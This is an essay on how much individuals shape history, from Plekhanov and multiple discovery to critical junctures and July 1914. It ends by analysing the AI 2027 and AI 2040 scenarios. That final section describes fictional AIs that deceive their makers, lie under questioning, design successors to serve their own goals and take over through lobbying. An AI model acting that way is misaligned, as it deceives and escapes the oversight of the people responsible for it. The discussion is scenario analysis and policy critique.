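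Plekhanov was more careful about substitutes when he asked why anyone should work for an outcome they believe to be inevitable. Suppose an event will follow from a sum of circumstances S, including one person's efforts, a. If that person goes to sleep, the sum falls to S − a. Somebody else may supply an effort b, and if b equals a, the event takes place on time. Otherwise it may come later, or less fully, or "may not take place at all". Whether a person is replaceable therefore depends on whether b equals a, which no general law guarantees. Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, found Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory and thought the subject largely irrelevant to Marxism, but considered him more perceptive about how much individual action explains.

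### Discoveries made more than once

In science and technology, two people sometimes make the same discovery independently. A historian can then say with some confidence that it depended on neither of them. Political history doesn't offer this kind of evidence, because we can't observe who would have taken a leader's place.

Early in life, the American sociologist William Ogburn listed several "great questions", including whether great men influence change independently of social forces, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*. In 1922 he and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 such cases by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. He pointed out that people had independently noticed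 the pattern since the early nineteenth century.

Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal case and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. He argued that in many of those cases, other scientists had been working towards the same discovery but stopped when they saw it published. He still left room for genius, which he saw as the ability to do alone what many others would have done between them. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, found that others had independently made at least 32 of his discoveries, but it had taken about thirty scientists.

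Even a long list of cases like these does not show how often multiple discovery happens, as (Roughly) Daily notes. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested thinking about the rate by imagining a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples. If they reach at random, the chance that exactly *k* men grab a given apple is about 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is roughly 2.718. About 368 apples go untouched, 368 are grabbed by one man, 184 by two and 61 by three. Merton's collection contained 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three, close to the model's 184 and 61.

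So the number of multiple discoveries is about what chance alone would produce, even if more than a third of the discoveries within reach at any time go unmade. In Price's orchard, 58% of the picked apples have only one picker and would have stayed on the tree without him. Merton could fairly reply that somebody would have found them in the next round, so the lists are better evidence that a discovery will come eventually than that it will come at a particular time.

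### Is the course of technology fixed?

The founders of the automation startup Mechanize draw a much larger conclusion from multiple discovery. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anybody chooses. They cite Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who found the same way of making aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers went to the patent office on the same day in 1876 with designs for almost identical telephones. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Google and Anthropic released comparable models within about a year of GPT-4's launch.

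Their other main evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years, yet like the Spanish they had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a monarch. But only the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships. Two societies can develop the same things in a similar order and still be thousands of years apart. That gap, along with smallpox and Cortés's local allies, helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs.

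Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have rejected some technologies. They argue that the United States could neglect nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so they think it is too early to say that people have rejected it. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", but accept that people may be able to delay or regulate it.

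This claim is more plausible than the essay's title, and nuclear weapons are a fair test of it. Nine states have them. Many others could have built them but did not, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Some of the states that abstained, including Japan and Germany, have American protection, so they kept some of the advantage. The record suggests that somebody will build a weapon like this, but that the number of states that do depends a good deal on alliances and treaties.

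The founders' critics disagree about how much choice people have over technology. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. keller, a self-described technological determinist, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that the founders give almost no argument that a fully automated world would be good. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what limits human agency. The founders have a commercial interest in their conclusion, and they end their essay by advertising for software engineers. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

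### Selection by competition

Barnett and colleagues appeal to incentives without saying much about how incentives overcome people who dislike the result. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, had proposed a mechanism in 2015. Most historians of technology at the time studied particular inventions in detail and saw people making choices. Dafoe thought they were missing large patterns, such as the long rise in the speed of transport and the use of energy. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he compared them to scientists who study how wind and stones make waves and dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water rises and falls with the moon.

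His mechanism is selection by competition, in which rivalry eliminates actors who decline an advantage or forces them to adopt it, so the survivors behave alike. Any group is free to ignore a new technology at first, but once one group uses it to become richer or stronger in war, its rivals have to follow or gradually lose land, trade and people to it. Eventually nearly every surviving group uses the technology, including groups that would have preferred a world without it.

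This kind of competition doesn't necessarily reward what is good for people. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence to AI, quotes MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Barnett and colleagues expect inevitable technologies to be welcome, but nothing in this mechanism supports that expectation.

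Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, brought gun-making under central control and kept most foreigners out. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within fifteen years the old government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could from the West. Dafoe overstates when he says that the Japanese forgot how to make guns, since many domains kept them and villagers used them against animals that raided their crops. But Japan did not keep up with European weapons for two centuries, and it could not continue that way once a stronger power took an interest.

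The example also shows when Dafoe expects his mechanism to work. The technology has to give a real advantage in war or trade, and at least one rival has to adopt it. The groups must be exposed to each other, which Japan, as an island, was not for a long time. Selection also needs time and works on large populations of societies, so it explains little about what a single government does in a given year. Dafoe adds that the pressure has weakened in the modern era because military competition has declined a great deal and countries share much more of a common culture. He also thinks several ideas behind modern AI came too early to be useful and had to wait for cheap computing. Once computing was cheap, any graduate student could experiment with them, so the breakthroughs were unlikely to come much later than they did.

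The idea has some statistical support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among states, which they treat as a sign of stronger competition. They argue that leaders promote new technology because they fear attack or coercion.

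Natural selection works on large populations over many generations, but the world has only a few great powers, and they rarely destroy one another. Selection that worked only by eliminating the losers would be very slow. Dafoe argues that governments select in advance. Their leaders imagine what would happen if they fell behind and act on it, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aircraft. This is much faster, but it depends on the leaders' judgement. A government that exaggerates a threat will adopt measures that competition didn't require, and one that trusts its rivals, or can check what they are doing, may hold back even where the theory implies it can't.

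Dafoe thinks individuals can also matter. He told 80,000 Hours that in crises and other moments of high leverage, a lot depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. He gave this as one of his reasons for joining DeepMind, where he could advise Demis Hassabis.

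## The case for contingency: turning points, and why chance is not individual power

Allan Dafoe makes an exception for crises, when he thinks a lot depends on the individuals involved. But an illness, a storm or a wrong turning can also matter more in a crisis than at other times, and writers who stress contingency have usually meant accidents like these.

### Cleopatra's nose and Carr's reply

Pascal's remark about Cleopatra's nose is based on the view that Mark Antony lost the battle of Actium in 31 BC, and with it the Roman world, because of his infatuation with her. J. B. Bury titled a 1916 essay "Cleopatra's Nose". He described such accidents as collisions between two independent chains of causes. Antony's passion and his rivalry with Octavian each had ordinary causes, but neither chain explains why the two collided.

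The historian E. H. Carr discussed a more recent case in *What Is History?* (1961). King Alexander of Greece died in the autumn of 1920 after a pet monkey bit him. His exiled father returned to the throne, and Greece then lost a war against Turkey. Winston Churchill remarked that a quarter of a million people had died of the bite. Carr accepted that such accidents had changed the course of history. He rejected Marx's suggestion that they only speed up or slow down events and cancel out in the end. He saw no reason why a second accident should make up for Lenin's early death.

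But Carr denied that accidents belong in a historian's explanations. He imagined that Jones, driving home drunk in a car with faulty brakes, kills Robinson at a blind corner. Robinson was crossing the road to buy cigarettes, and would have lived if he had not smoked. Discouraging smoking would not reduce road deaths, but sober drivers, working brakes and better visibility at corners would. Carr concluded that "accidental causes cannot be generalised", and so they teach no lessons.

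William James had applied much the same test to the icy doorstep, but he used it to defend the influence of individuals, so the test can hardly settle the dispute. It picks out the causes that are useful to know about, which may not be all the causes an event depended on.

Carr was also too quick to assume that accidents teach nothing. The monkey bite itself may offer no general lesson, but a country whose war policy can change because one man of 27 dies has a weakness that other countries may share. Carr himself quotes Montesquieu, who wrote that if one lost battle ruins a state, some general cause must have made it that vulnerable.

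### The argument over what might have been

Carr called discussing might-have-beens a parlour game, and noticed that people mostly do it about events they regret. He had seen a talk advertised on whether the Russian Revolution was inevitable, and thought the same title about the Wars of the Roses would have looked like a joke.

But it is hard to write history without counterfactuals. A historian who writes that a person or event made a difference is claiming that things would have gone otherwise without them, as the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016). To limit such claims, Niall Ferguson, who edited the collection *Virtual History* (1997), wanted historians to consider only the alternatives that people at the time had considered and written down. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's review of the collection,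 *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), defended the use of counterfactuals. It argued that hindsight makes outcomes look certain, so structural historians overlook how uncertain things were for the people making the decisions.

Richard Evans, who attacked counterfactual history in *Altered Pasts*, objects that its writers change a single event and then describe decades of consequences with a confidence they would not accept from a Marxist. He also suspects them of wishful thinking. In a review of Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Evans (2014) recalled asking the Archduke's grandson what would have happened if the assassin had failed in 1914. The grandson thought there would have been no world war and the Habsburg monarchy would have survived.

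Arithmetic supports part of Evans's objection. If each step in an imagined chain of events is 80% likely, given the steps before it, a chain of two steps has a 64% chance of being right, but a chain of ten has only an 11% chance. The philosopher Veli Virmajoki similarly argues in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* that critics have worried too much about the choice of starting point and that tracking what follows is the more serious problem. Lebow's book on the Archduke offers two alternative twentieth centuries, one better than the real one and one worse, and neither is likely to be right in detail. This problem doesn't weaken the short claim that the assassin could easily have missed.

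### Sensitive outcomes and personal causes

In *Historical contingency* (1997), Ben-Menahem proposed treating contingency as sensitivity to initial conditions. Under this definition, contingency is a matter of degree and is compatible with every detail having a cause. Other writers have used the word to mean chance, unpredictability or free will, as quotations in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* show.

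A person can also make a difference without having power. Suppose two drifting boats start a millimetre apart and the gap doubles every day. After twenty days they are about a kilometre apart, so a tiny push at the start makes a large difference. But a sailor trying to use this to finish within a metre of a buoy would have to choose the starting point to within a thousandth of a millimetre, and nothing else could be allowed to disturb the boat on the way. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who made the butterfly effect famous, said in a 1972 talk that a flap of wings which can help to produce a tornado "can equally well be instrumental in preventing a tornado" (quoted in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*). If power means getting the result one is aiming at, then hardly anyone has power in a very sensitive situation, even though almost everyone makes a difference.

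The two questions, how sensitive an outcome was and whether its cause was personal, give four combinations.

| | Personal cause | Impersonal cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive outcome** | Hitler becomes chancellor of Germany, January 1933 | An atomic bomb destroys Nagasaki instead of Kokura, August 1945 |
| **Robust outcome** | European judges rule that European law overrides national law, 1964 | Epidemics kill much of the Indigenous population of the Americas after 1492 |

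Kokura was the intended target of the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The bomber's crew made three runs over Kokura but could not see the aiming point through cloud and smoke, so they flew on to Nagasaki. Tens of thousands of people lived or died because of poor visibility, not any leader's character. But the visibility had little effect on whether a second Japanese city suffered an atomic attack, because the crew had a reserve target.

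The epidemics did not depend on any particular captain or king, because the peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox or measles, and any lasting contact with Europe would have brought these diseases sooner or later.

The judges of the European Court of Justice caused the ruling of 1964, since they wrote it. But the court gained authority from the doctrine and received a steady flow of cases, so it would probably have reached the same conclusion a few years later. A person can cause something that would have happened anyway, so a biographer who traces an event to someone's decision has not yet shown that the event depended on that person.

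### Critical junctures

The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen tried to define turning points more precisely in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). They define a critical juncture as a period, short compared with the process it starts, in which choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. A juncture is critical only for a particular institution, so the same year can be a critical juncture for a country's party system but not for its courts.

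Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a juncture was in two ways. The probability jump is how far the juncture raised the probability of the outcome, and how close to certainty it left it. The temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted relative to the juncture itself. They combine the two in a formula:

criticalness = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₂ / *T*₁)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, *P*₁ is its probability afterwards, *T*₁ is the length of the juncture and *T*₂ is the length of the process that follows. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33 on the first part of the formula, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05, even if it comes hours before the event and gets all the attention. The logarithm in the second part keeps events from scoring highly just because they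 are remote.

Their main example, taken from a study by the historian Henry Turner, is Germany in January 1933. Turner thought that by then Germany could no longer return to full democracy, but could still have come under a military government instead. The Nazis had been losing votes, and many officers disliked Hitler. Turner counted about a dozen men whose choices mattered, and concluded from the documents that all of them were free to choose. One month of decisions led to a regime that lasted twelve years, which is 144 times as long, and the natural logarithm of 144 is about 5. The doctrine of the European judges took from the 1960s until 1979 to gain acceptance everywhere, so the logarithm of the same ratio would be below 2 even if its effects lasted a century.

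Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933 is good evidence that individuals can matter, but weaker evidence for great-man theory. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, expected to control Hitler and so persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. Within six months Hitler had banned or dissolved every other party. Papen made an enormous difference but got almost nothing he wanted. Hitler is a better candidate for Sidney Hook's event-making man, since he had turned down lesser posts and held out for the chancellorship, but his gamble could pay off only because others misjudged him.

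An even odder case is Article 177 of the European Economic Community's founding treaty, which lets a national court ask the European Court how to interpret European law. Capoccia and Kelemen quote earlier scholars who traced the article to a suggestion by a low-level German customs official and thought the governments had not foreseen its impact. The article gave the court a stream of cases and made allies of national judges, who could use European law in their own domestic battles. Capoccia and Kelemen count the article as a critical juncture, but probably not the court's famous rulings of the 1960s. If so, a low-level official did more for European law than the judges who wrote those rulings, probably without knowing it.

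Accounts of critical junctures can also overstate the role of chance. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Small events, such as a dog running into the traffic, push a few more drivers to one side, the others follow for safety, and the habit becomes permanent. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that politics seldom works like this, because some people have far more power than others. An official with police to enforce a rule may settle at once what chance would have decided among a crowd of drivers. Paris, for example, adopted an official rule of keeping right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it across much of Europe.

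Capoccia and Kelemen do not want historians to actually calculate scores, since nobody can observe the probability of a Nazi regime on 1 January 1933. The formula is more useful for finding where two historians disagree. Their definition of a critical juncture mentions choices, but the formula contains only probabilities and lengths of time. A storm would get the same score as a statesman who changed the probability by the same amount, so a high score shows that a moment mattered but not that anyone's personal qualities did.

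They also insist that a juncture need not end in change. An institution can come close to collapse and recover, as several European democracies did between the wars, and a historian who studies only the collapses will misjudge what caused them. Stanislav Petrov's shift in 1983 might therefore count as a juncture, although nothing followed from it. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* instead calls a juncture critical only if it leaves an identifiable legacy. This rule is easier to apply because a legacy leaves evidence, but it excludes the near misses, which anyone trying to prevent a disaster would most want to study.

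Hillel Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints and open a juncture, from productive conditions, which then determine the outcome. In Germany, mass unemployment and a parliament without a working majority were permissive conditions. They left the choice of chancellor to a few men around an elderly president, and the intrigues of January then led to the choice of Hitler over a general.

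This resembles Thomas Carlyle's image of lightning igniting dry fuel, but Carlyle assumed the lightning had to be a great man. Soifer's productive condition could equally be an illness or a badly worded telegram. The distinction also means that a structural historian and a biographer can both be right about the same event, if one explains why the choice existed and the other explains why it turned out as it did.

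### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a group of young Bosnian conspirators tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo. One threw a bomb, but the archduke was unhurt. Later that morning the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped to back up near Gavrilo Princip, another of the conspirators, who shot the archduke dead. Austria blamed Serbia, and within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were at war.

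A small change in events could have saved the Archduke. The Washington Times (2014), reviewing Lebow's book, notes that the pistol might have jammed, the driver might have kept going, or the Archduke might have left town after the bomb. The murder was therefore contingent, but the war was contingent only if nothing else would have started it.

Lebow thinks the assassination at Sarajevo was necessary for the First World War. His best argument is that it gave the war party in Vienna its occasion and also removed the person best placed to resist that party, since the Archduke had opposed a war against Serbia. A border incident or the murder of an ambassador would have provided the occasion but left the Archduke alive. Other historians regard the assassination as one of many events that could have started the same war. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and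 Levy, 2005) includes both views, with Lebow writing about contingency and Paul Schroeder calling the war unavoidable.

*War and Responsibility*, an essay in the Washington Free Beacon, gives a different reason to doubt that the Sarajevo assassination was decisive. It treats the murder as a pretext, because leaders in Berlin and Vienna wanted war and deliberately prevented a diplomatic settlement. If so, another pretext might have served them just as well. But this is not a structural explanation, since it blames particular men. The war could have happened even if any one pretext had been missing, and still have depended heavily on who was in office. Calling an outcome robust therefore means little without saying what kind of change it would have survived.

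Simple probabilities help show what the two sides disagree about. Probability here can mean the share of possible histories in which something happens, as ASA Comparative-Historical Sociology's *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* defines it. Suppose each year from 1914 had a 15% chance of a trigger that would start a general war. The chance of war within ten years is then 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, although the chance of its starting in 1914 is only 15%. If the Archduke survives and 1914 passes quietly, there is still a 77% chance of war in the following nine years, so the war is robust even though its date is contingent.

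If the chance of a trigger was only 2% a year, a Europe that got through 1914 without war would have had about a 17% chance of war in the next nine years, so without the wrong turning it would probably have stayed at peace. Both sides can agree on everything that happened in Sarajevo and still disagree about whether it mattered, because they assume different yearly chances of a trigger.

The historical record is only weak evidence about which rate is closer. Between 1905 and 1913, Europe came through crises over Morocco and Bosnia and two Balkan wars without a general war. Nine years of peace are much more likely at 2% a year (83%) than at 15% (23%), but a war in the tenth year is much more likely at 15%. Nine years of peace followed by war are therefore only about twice as likely at the higher rate. The evidence is weaker still given that historians study this decade because it ended in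 war.

The yearly risk of war also need not have stayed the same. German generals feared that Russian rearmament, due for completion around 1917, would make their plan for a quick victory in the west unworkable. This gave them a reason to want war early and might have made them more cautious later. If the risk was 15% a year but lasted only until the end of 1917, the chance of war after a quiet 1914 falls to 39%. Someone who believes that Europe was close to war in 1914 can therefore still believe that the murder was decisive, provided the risk was about to fall.

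A delay could have mattered even if war was nearly certain. Emperor Franz Joseph died in November 1916, so by 1917 the Archduke would have been on the throne. A general war might still have come, but Austria-Hungary would have had a ruler who had argued against fighting Serbia, and Russia would have finished rearming. The driver's wrong turn helped decide when Europe went to war and under what conditions, although he was only trying to follow the route.

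## What AI takeover scenarios assume about who decides

At the decisive moment of *AI 2027*, a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that may be plotting against its makers. Unlike the driver in Sarajevo, who had no idea that his turn mattered, everyone involved knows that a great deal depends on them. Depending on the vote, humanity either dies out or prospers. But most of what leads up to the vote would have happened under almost any leaders, so individuals seem to have less power in the story than the single vote suggests.

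### Conditions and choices in AI 2027

Much of the story in Kokotajlo and colleagues' account follows from who has computer chips. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, partly because American export controls keep it from buying the best chips. By August 2027 its share is 10%, against 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies together. DeepCent has a stolen OpenBrain model by then, but it still progresses at half OpenBrain's speed, mainly for lack of chips. A more gifted Chinese leader could hardly have closed that gap within a year. But American officials helped create the gap by restricting chip exports in 2022, so whether it counts as a condition or as the result of a decision depends on when the story begins.

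The companies' opinions follow from their positions in the race. OpenBrain's American rivals call for immediate regulation in July 2027, when they realize they can no longer keep up. In September, OpenBrain's safety team reports that its newest system, Agent-4, seems to be working against the company. The company's leaders are interested in going back to an older model, but DeepCent is only two months behind and they fear handing it the lead.

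The AI in the story becomes deceptive because its training rewards it for looking honest, not because anyone sets out to build a deceptive AI. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned in both endings, so the problem does not depend on which company or country does the training. In that respect it resembles a multiple discovery. But it does depend on priorities. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly blame managers who would not give up performance for safety, and they suggest that a more careful company might spend 40% of its computing budget on training for the intended goals, instead of 1%.

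Other events begin with someone's decision. In mid-2026 China's General Secretary commits his country to an all-out AI programme and starts to merge its companies' research. He had hoped to build up manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but he gives in when hawks in his party warn him about the race. This closely matches Allan Dafoe's idea that governments imagine falling behind and act before it happens. The General Secretary is almost the only leader in the story with tastes of his own, and he sets them aside because of the rivalry. His reluctance may still have delayed China, since a leader who liked software might have started earlier.

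The American President has even less personality. In February 2027 an aide gives him options that include nationalizing OpenBrain. He defers to his advisers, who are tech industry leaders, and adds some security requirements to a contract. In October the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when the employees protest.

The whistleblower, who gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, has more effect than either of them. Without the leak, there might have been no public outcry and no committee. But several researchers had seen the memo and shared its worries, so somebody else might have leaked it. The leak came even though OpenBrain, fearing one, had already pushed out staff who sympathized with AI safety. A leak as early as October was less certain. In the race ending, OpenBrain has a new system, Agent-5, a month after the leak,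 and it keeps alarming evidence from reaching the committee, so a leak in December might have come too late.

### The committee's vote

The Oversight Committee consists of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not list its members or say how each one voted. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed.

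In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so the fate of humanity depends on two people changing their minds. If only one had done so, the committee would have tied. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are just as present in the ending where the committee votes to continue. It does not explain what made the difference.

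After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 steadily gains authority. In November the General Secretary, who is losing the race and has heard evidence of misalignment from his own experts, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when America is winning, and he agrees with them. A different decision here might have changed the outcome too, and AI 2027 gives it only a few sentences.

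After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down on this evidence but loses its lead because of the delay. The President then uses emergency powers to sell most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain. The sale raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share, and OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again.

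Slowing down therefore works only because the United States has more chips than China, an advantage that nobody on the committee created. If China had as many, the same vote might have handed the lead to DeepCent, whose AI is also misaligned. China's leaders never get a comparable choice. They suspect their own system is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so they settle for a quick remedy that fails. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain China's decision by its position in the race, while they allow the American decision to go either way.

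AI Futures Project has since changed this part of the background. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, because by early 2026 no single company dominated the real race. A company with such a short lead has more to lose from a pause, no matter who runs it.

### How much depended on the vote

The vote looks very different on Capoccia and Kelemen's two measures of a critical juncture, temporal leverage and the probability jump. Its temporal leverage is enormous, because the crisis lasts a few weeks and extinction is permanent. But the same is true of anything that contributes to extinction, so we learn little about the vote in particular from this measure.

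The size of the probability jump depends on how well a slowdown would work. Suppose the vote was a toss-up, and continuing meant a 95% chance of AI takeover. If slowing down would have cut the chance to 5%, the overall chance before the vote was 50%, and the decision to continue added 45 percentage points. If slowing down would have cut it only to 60%, the chance was already 77.5% before the committee voted, and the decision added 17.5 points.

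These numbers are invented, but AI 2027 suggests that the smaller jump is closer to the truth, since it says that its slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about the technical work. Late in that ending, in April, the researchers know they have only one chance to get a superintelligence right, and they go ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The same competition made the committee hesitate the previous October.

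Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the hopeful ending second, by returning to the same fork and looking for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. It shows how things could go well but gives little indication of how likely that is. They did not claim that the committee was equally likely to go either way, as the two 6–4 votes might suggest.

### Whether anyone's character matters

The committee members in this part of the story are eventful people in Sidney Hook's sense. A misaligned AI, some alert researchers and a leak have already created the choice they face, and they can make it because of the seats they hold. This is not great-man theory. A believer in great men would want to know what was special about the two people who changed sides, and Kokotajlo and colleagues do not even name them.

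That does not make them replaceable. Their positions explain why their decision had such large effects, but other people in the same positions might have decided differently. The scenario is equally consistent with the view that a more cautious executive would have saved the world and the view that nearly any executive would have given in to the fear of China, and that the slowdown vote was luck.

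Kokotajlo and colleagues give character more attention after the vote to slow down, when the committee members realize how much power an obedient superintelligence would give them. Some members fantasize about taking over the world. Nobody tries, the authors say, because some of those who could are not sociopaths, and the sociopaths fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The committee then lets every member read the records of everyone else's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can plot in secret. The authors leave open whether the committee will eventually hand its power back to democratic institutions, and find both outcomes plausible. They list "virtuous people winning power struggles" among the things the hopeful ending requires.

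Scott Alexander, a co-author, relies less on virtue. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expects that a few dozen or so tech oligarchs and officials would control a successfully aligned AI, but would be too divided to become crushing dictators. Rivalry would restrain them even if none of them were good. This structural explanation would fail if one faction defeated the others.

Agent-5 is the strongest candidate for an event-making person. It has exceptional ability and a fixed purpose, and it opens up a path to power that its makers have not noticed. Yet it gains authority by ordinary lobbying, among people who already want to believe it is safe and are more worried about China. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If they are right, an AI could take over without being a political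 genius, because the race has already given people reasons to trust it.

### A wise America, by stipulation

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same team starts from a similar situation but has the United States make only good decisions. The AI Futures Project's blog post announcing the scenario, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as plausible enough to aim for. Without the plan, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), also by Alexander, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals must behave believably and will undermine it if they have reason to.

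The plan depends on an agreement that neither side can easily cheat on. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control the supply of new ones. They use sales records and the size of data centres to find about 98.5% of the existing chips, and move them to sites that the other country's inspectors can monitor. In the scenario, China hides the remaining 1.5%. A secret project with so few chips would, by the scenario's calculations, need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which sets a deadline for the whole plan.

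Both countries then let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use these to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the countries do not pause permanently because they expect such a pause to collapse within years or decades, and fear that somebody would secretly build a superintelligence before then.

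China's part in Plan A rests on its incentives. Its leaders worry about social disruption and loss of control, much as the Americans do, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. China behaves in much the same way in *AI 2027*, where it wants an arms control treaty by August 2027 and offers concessions in November, but the United States refuses because it is ahead. Plan A therefore mainly changes Washington's behaviour, and the team's own forecast suggests that Washington is where a deal is hardest to get.

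A president who secured such a deal would be close to Hook's event-making man, since he would have succeeded with an option that American officials in *AI 2027* consider extreme and unlikely. But one wise president would not be enough, because a ten-year agreement has to survive at least two presidential elections and many votes in Congress. Alexander suggests that trustworthy AI forecasters could keep voters and politicians on course by showing them where each policy would lead. The deal would then depend on the good judgement of a whole political system, which is a much larger assumption than one exceptional leader.

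### Friedman's objection

Plan A's authors do not expect it to happen. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they individually give it a 3–15% chance, and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, equivalent to a steady risk of a little over 6% a year. Rodriguez and Cox report higher odds of 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes. They also report that Daniel Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead.

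The newsletter writer Dave Friedman credits Plan A for this candour but thinks it leaves out the hardest part. He argues that a story cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees whose research and who inspects military sites. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that Washington would be least willing to make these concessions, while a deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

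Better inspection cannot produce a deal when the two sides' minimum terms are incompatible. Suppose Washington would accept only a deal that left it at least six months ahead, and Beijing only one that left it at most three months behind. No terms would satisfy both, even if each side could see everything the other did.

But Friedman is too quick to dismiss the authors' hope that leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger. If American leaders came to believe that racing might kill everyone, they might settle for a lead of two months, which would leave room for a deal. Fear of a common danger makes having no agreement worse for both sides, so each may accept terms it would otherwise refuse, even though fear doesn't settle who gets what. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. That is possible,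 and neither he nor the authors can show how a frightened government would weigh the danger against keeping control of its own AI.

Friedman's point about what governments can do is harder to answer. An American president cannot simply order private laboratories and data centres to join a new system, because Congress controls the money, companies can sue, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its industries but is bad at independent audits and at admitting what its military does. Friedman says the plan assumes each country has the other's strengths as well as its own. He also notes that much of the monitoring technology does not exist yet, although the plan needs it to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years.

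A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that if voters and politicians became as alarmed as the plan requires, the government might simply take over the AI companies, which would be easier to explain in an election campaign than a verified treaty. The reader saw strong political motives for this but could not find it among the plan's possibilities. Assuming that America makes only good decisions hides this problem, because a public frightened enough to support the plan may prefer a cruder policy.

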